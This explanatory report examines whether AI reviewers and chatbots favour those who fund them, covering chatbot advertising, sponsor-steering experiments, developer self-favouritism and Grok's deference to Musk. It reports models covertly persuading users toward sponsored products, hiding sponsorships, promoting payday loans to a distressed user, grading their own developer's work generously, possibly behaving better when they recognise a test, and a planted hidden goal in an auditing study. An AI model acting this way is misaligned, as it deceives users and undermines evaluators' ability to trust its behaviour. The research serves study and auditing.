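Contracts don't show how the parties apply them in practice, so reviewers would also need to publish a log of what they asked for and what the developer refused. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack comes close to such a log, with dates for METR's main data requests, its drafts and OpenAI's replies. If a developer refuses before any agreement exists, there is usually no public record. In September 2026, however, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*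 (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing. Readers can't conclude much from a single refusal unless they know how many requests Anthropic received and accepted, and from whom.

The most direct test is whether reviewers keep their access after a critical report. In a study of four developers published in May 2026, METR found that AI agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR access again that summer. This is encouraging, but METR had avoided comparing the companies, so neither had been named the worst.

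A convincing comparison would need many more cases. Suppose developers invite reviewers back 90% of the time after a lenient report and 50% of the time after a critical one, the same rates as in the earlier example of a paid auditor. Researchers would need about 20 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If six developers each gave access to two outside teams a year, and half the reports were critical, collecting enough reports would take more than three years.

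Even then, the comparison would miss reviewers who softened their reports because they expected to lose access. A developer could address that by guaranteeing an evaluator access for a fixed term, such as three years, regardless of what the evaluator published. If reports became harsher after the guarantee began, and the models and tests had not changed enough to explain it, the earlier reports had probably been too lenient.

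## Do deployed systems favour those who fund them?

Far more people ask chatbots for advice than read reviews of them. Some ask about the chatbot's developer or a company that pays the developer, so a funder may gain more from slanted answers than from a slanted review.

A funder's interests can influence an AI system's answers in four ways. During training, developers choose the text a model learns from and the feedback that steers it towards some answers, so a model can come to favour its developer even if nobody intends it. A company that builds a product on a model can write standing instructions for it, called a system prompt, which users don't normally see. An advertiser can pay for a place in or beside the answer. A developer that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to train the model to keep people chatting. The flattering GPT-4o update, which users liked in trials,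 suggests how such training could make answers worse.

Keeping advertisements apart from answers blocks paid placement, but has no effect on training or system prompts.

### Advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, to logged-in adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By October the advertisements had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Google has shown advertisements in its AI Overviews since 2024. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of them.

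OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put revenue from the advertisements at $1 billion a year and ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. That is less than a dollar per user per year, a weak reason to risk users' trust, but OpenAI reached that rate in under 200 days and is still expanding.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company labels them, sets them apart from the answer, and says it keeps them away from subjects such as health and politics. The software that selects them runs separately from the system that writes replies, although a language model reads the conversation to nominate candidate ads. This design makes it unlikely that an advertiser's payment directly changes a reply. Advertising could still influence replies more slowly if OpenAI trained later models to give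 the kinds of answer that bring in more clicks.

OpenAI also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Reece (2026), a software developer, replied that a company making money from advertisements will find it hard not to optimise for more of them.

Outsiders can check who sees the advertisements, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines this on a large scale. It is much harder to find out whether an answer would have been different without the advertisements. Advertisers can't help, because they don't see the queries that OpenAI's system matches to their advertisements, and *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that this won't change soon.

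People on the free plan can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer daily messages, which makes a partial test possible. A reviewer could open many similar accounts, turn advertisements off in a random half, and ask the same questions from each one. This would detect answers that change when an advertisement appears, but not whether OpenAI had trained the model to favour advertisers in general, since both halves would use the same model.

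### Models told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the company deploying a model asks it to favour sponsors. They gave 23 models a system prompt for a flight-booking assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the result.

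Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a related test, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

These results show how easily a company can steer a model, but they don't show that any developer has steered its own chatbot this way. People might expect such treatment from an airline's website, but probably not from a general chatbot.

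Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and OpenAI's 53%. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0%, respectively. This defence is easy for people who know to use it, but Maier and colleagues see no equally easy one against the promotion of harmful products. When the system prompt named payday lenders as sponsors, OpenAI's two models promoted such loans to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

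In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8%, which was not significantly higher. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. The effects were similar across the five models in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

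Only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias. In another group, the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, but 55.5% still chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), and only about 15% noticed.

It is less clear that the buyers were worse off. Between 30% and 39% of each group preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar, and the groups did not differ significantly. Among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points after they learned about the sponsorship. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that a model's choice of product doesn't measure how much the buyer benefits.

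The experiment supports OpenAI's decision to keep advertisements out of answers, because position had little effect and most of the effect came from the chatbot's own words. It is less reassuring about "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI began testing in September, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an advertisement in ChatGPT, a user can chat with an agent that a business sponsors. The user knows who is paying, but the results for the labelled books suggest that this knowledge may not help much.

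### Favour towards the developer

A model may also favour its own developer without being told to. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, including one that asked whether the story was grounds for a boycott. Other AI models scored how favourably each answer treated the company, without being told which model had written it.

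Finke and Casper then compared how models treated their own developer with how they treated the other companies, allowing for how damaging each story was and how harsh each model was in general. On a scale from 0 (no favour) to 1 (the most extreme favour possible), xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant favour. On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's score amounts to about 0.6 points and OpenAI's to about 0.14, which is too small to notice in a single conversation.

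This is strong evidence that the pattern exists. Finke and Casper registered their plan in advance and found no sign that judges were more generous when a story concerned the judge's own developer. The cause is uncertain. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be even-handed on political and social topics, but also to avoid harming the company's reputation through the model's own actions. Training on flattering text by employees could have a similar effect. A keyword search also flagged suspicions that a negative story was fake in 22% of Claude models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies.

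In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) changed only the company's name in otherwise identical questions. In one, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these results, because they designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first.

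In their most revealing case, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one asked for relevant research. One well-known paper argues that people can reshape a job to make it more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the dull job was at Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so a reader of either answer would see nothing wrong. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers about an offer from Anthropic, while the other models almost never mentioned one.

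Betley and colleagues also tested whether AI agents mark their own developer's work more generously. One model wrote four answers to each question, and the researchers randomly labelled them as the work of different models. An unbiased marker would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on mathematics. Both agents became unbiased on general questions when told to load only the questions and answers. Reviewers who use AI markers can easily take the same precaution, though it wouldn't stop a model recognising and preferring its own style.

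Several developers have a more direct financial interest in the code their models write, because they also sell cloud services or have close ties to companies that do. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on 20 programming scenarios that several providers' services could handle. The controls were models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no known tie to any of the providers. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the controls when it wrote single pieces of code, and 39.2 points more often when it built a whole project as an agent. For Amazon's Nova Pro, the differences were 12.2 and 30.8 points. Six of the ten models showed a significant preference for their own provider on single pieces of code.

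A customer who builds on one company's services may find it expensive to leave, so these choices could be worth a lot to the provider. But Catal and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of intent. Google's models may have been trained on more of Google's documentation.

### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before answering a contested question. Musk founded and controlled xAI. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel".

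Willison found no instruction to do this in Grok's system prompt and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that when asked for its opinion, Grok reasoned that an AI has none and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

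The explanation is plausible, partly because Grok displayed its searches, which the company could have hidden. But Grok might well have answered differently if Musk had held the opposite opinion, even if nobody intended this. Its answer was therefore probably not independent of the interests of the man who controlled the company.

A more direct case came earlier, in February 2025. As Finke and Casper recount, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to block sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed the change after users found it.

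Finke and Casper's high score for xAI's models in 2026 doesn't show that the July correction failed. Their stories were about AI companies, not Musk's politics, and they accessed the models through an API, where the public chatbot's system prompt probably didn't apply.

### Testing with matched prompts

Changing only the company's name can also reveal favour towards an advertiser. Suppose an airline called Northway starts advertising with Larkfield, the hypothetical developer. A reviewer writes many versions of a question in which a traveller describes a delayed flight and asks whether to use the airline again. Half the versions name Northway and half name Southline, a similar airline that doesn't advertise with Larkfield. Larkfield's chatbot answers yes 62% of the time for Northway and 50% for Southline.

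Northway may have a better reputation than the other airline, so the reviewer puts the same questions to models from developers that neither airline pays. If those models answer yes 54% of the time for Northway and 50% for the other airline, reputation accounts for about 4 points of the gap in Larkfield's chatbot, leaving an excess of 8. With 400 answers in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for that excess runs from about −2 to 18 points, so chance could explain it. With 2,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 4 to 12. These figures assume that the answers are independent, which is why the wording of the questions has to vary. Over a million real conversations about Northway, an excess of 8 points would mean 80,000 additional recommendations.

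The excess might still come from something peculiar in Larkfield's training data, and sampling answers over time helps to check this. If the excess was only 1 point before Northway began advertising, it has since grown by 7 points, with an interval of about 1 to 13. This comparison requires answers from before the advertising began, so the reviewer must start collecting them before knowing which contracts will matter. The evidence would be stronger if the excess disappeared when the contract ended.

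### What matched prompts can miss

A chatbot may have much more information about a real user than about a new test account, which has no history. In the flight experiment, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored option to 74% of well-off users and 27% of poorer ones, so a reviewer who posed as only one kind of user would badly misjudge how often it recommends sponsored options. Reviewers can invent histories for their accounts, but they have to guess which details affect the recommendations.

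Developers also change models without telling anyone. GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight in 45% of the trials that Maier and colleagues ran, while the results of Wu and colleagues implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues think OpenAI had most likely changed the model it offered under that name. If such a change coincided with a new advertising contract, it could be mistaken for the contract's effect or hide that effect.

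A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Finke and Casper found that, at each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least. This could mean that the developers had made progress or that their newer models were better at recognising a test.

A funder's influence is even harder to separate from an ordinary pattern in the training data. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) compared matched pairs of searches and advertisements that differed in the company named. A model rated one job platform's advertisements as 2.7 percentage points more likely to be relevant than another's, and the paper suggests that well-known advertisers may have an advantage. Companies with large advertising budgets are usually also famous, so the influence of the richest funders is often the hardest to distinguish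 from the effect of their fame.

The people running the tests may have interests too. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry that testers in the US executive branch have good reason to look for models that favour a developer, but little reason to look for models that favour the officials they work for. They want Congress to set up its own technical team. In the meantime, they want independent researchers to start testing, since many officials use the same commercial models as the public. But outsiders can usually only ask those models questions. In one experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask questions failed.
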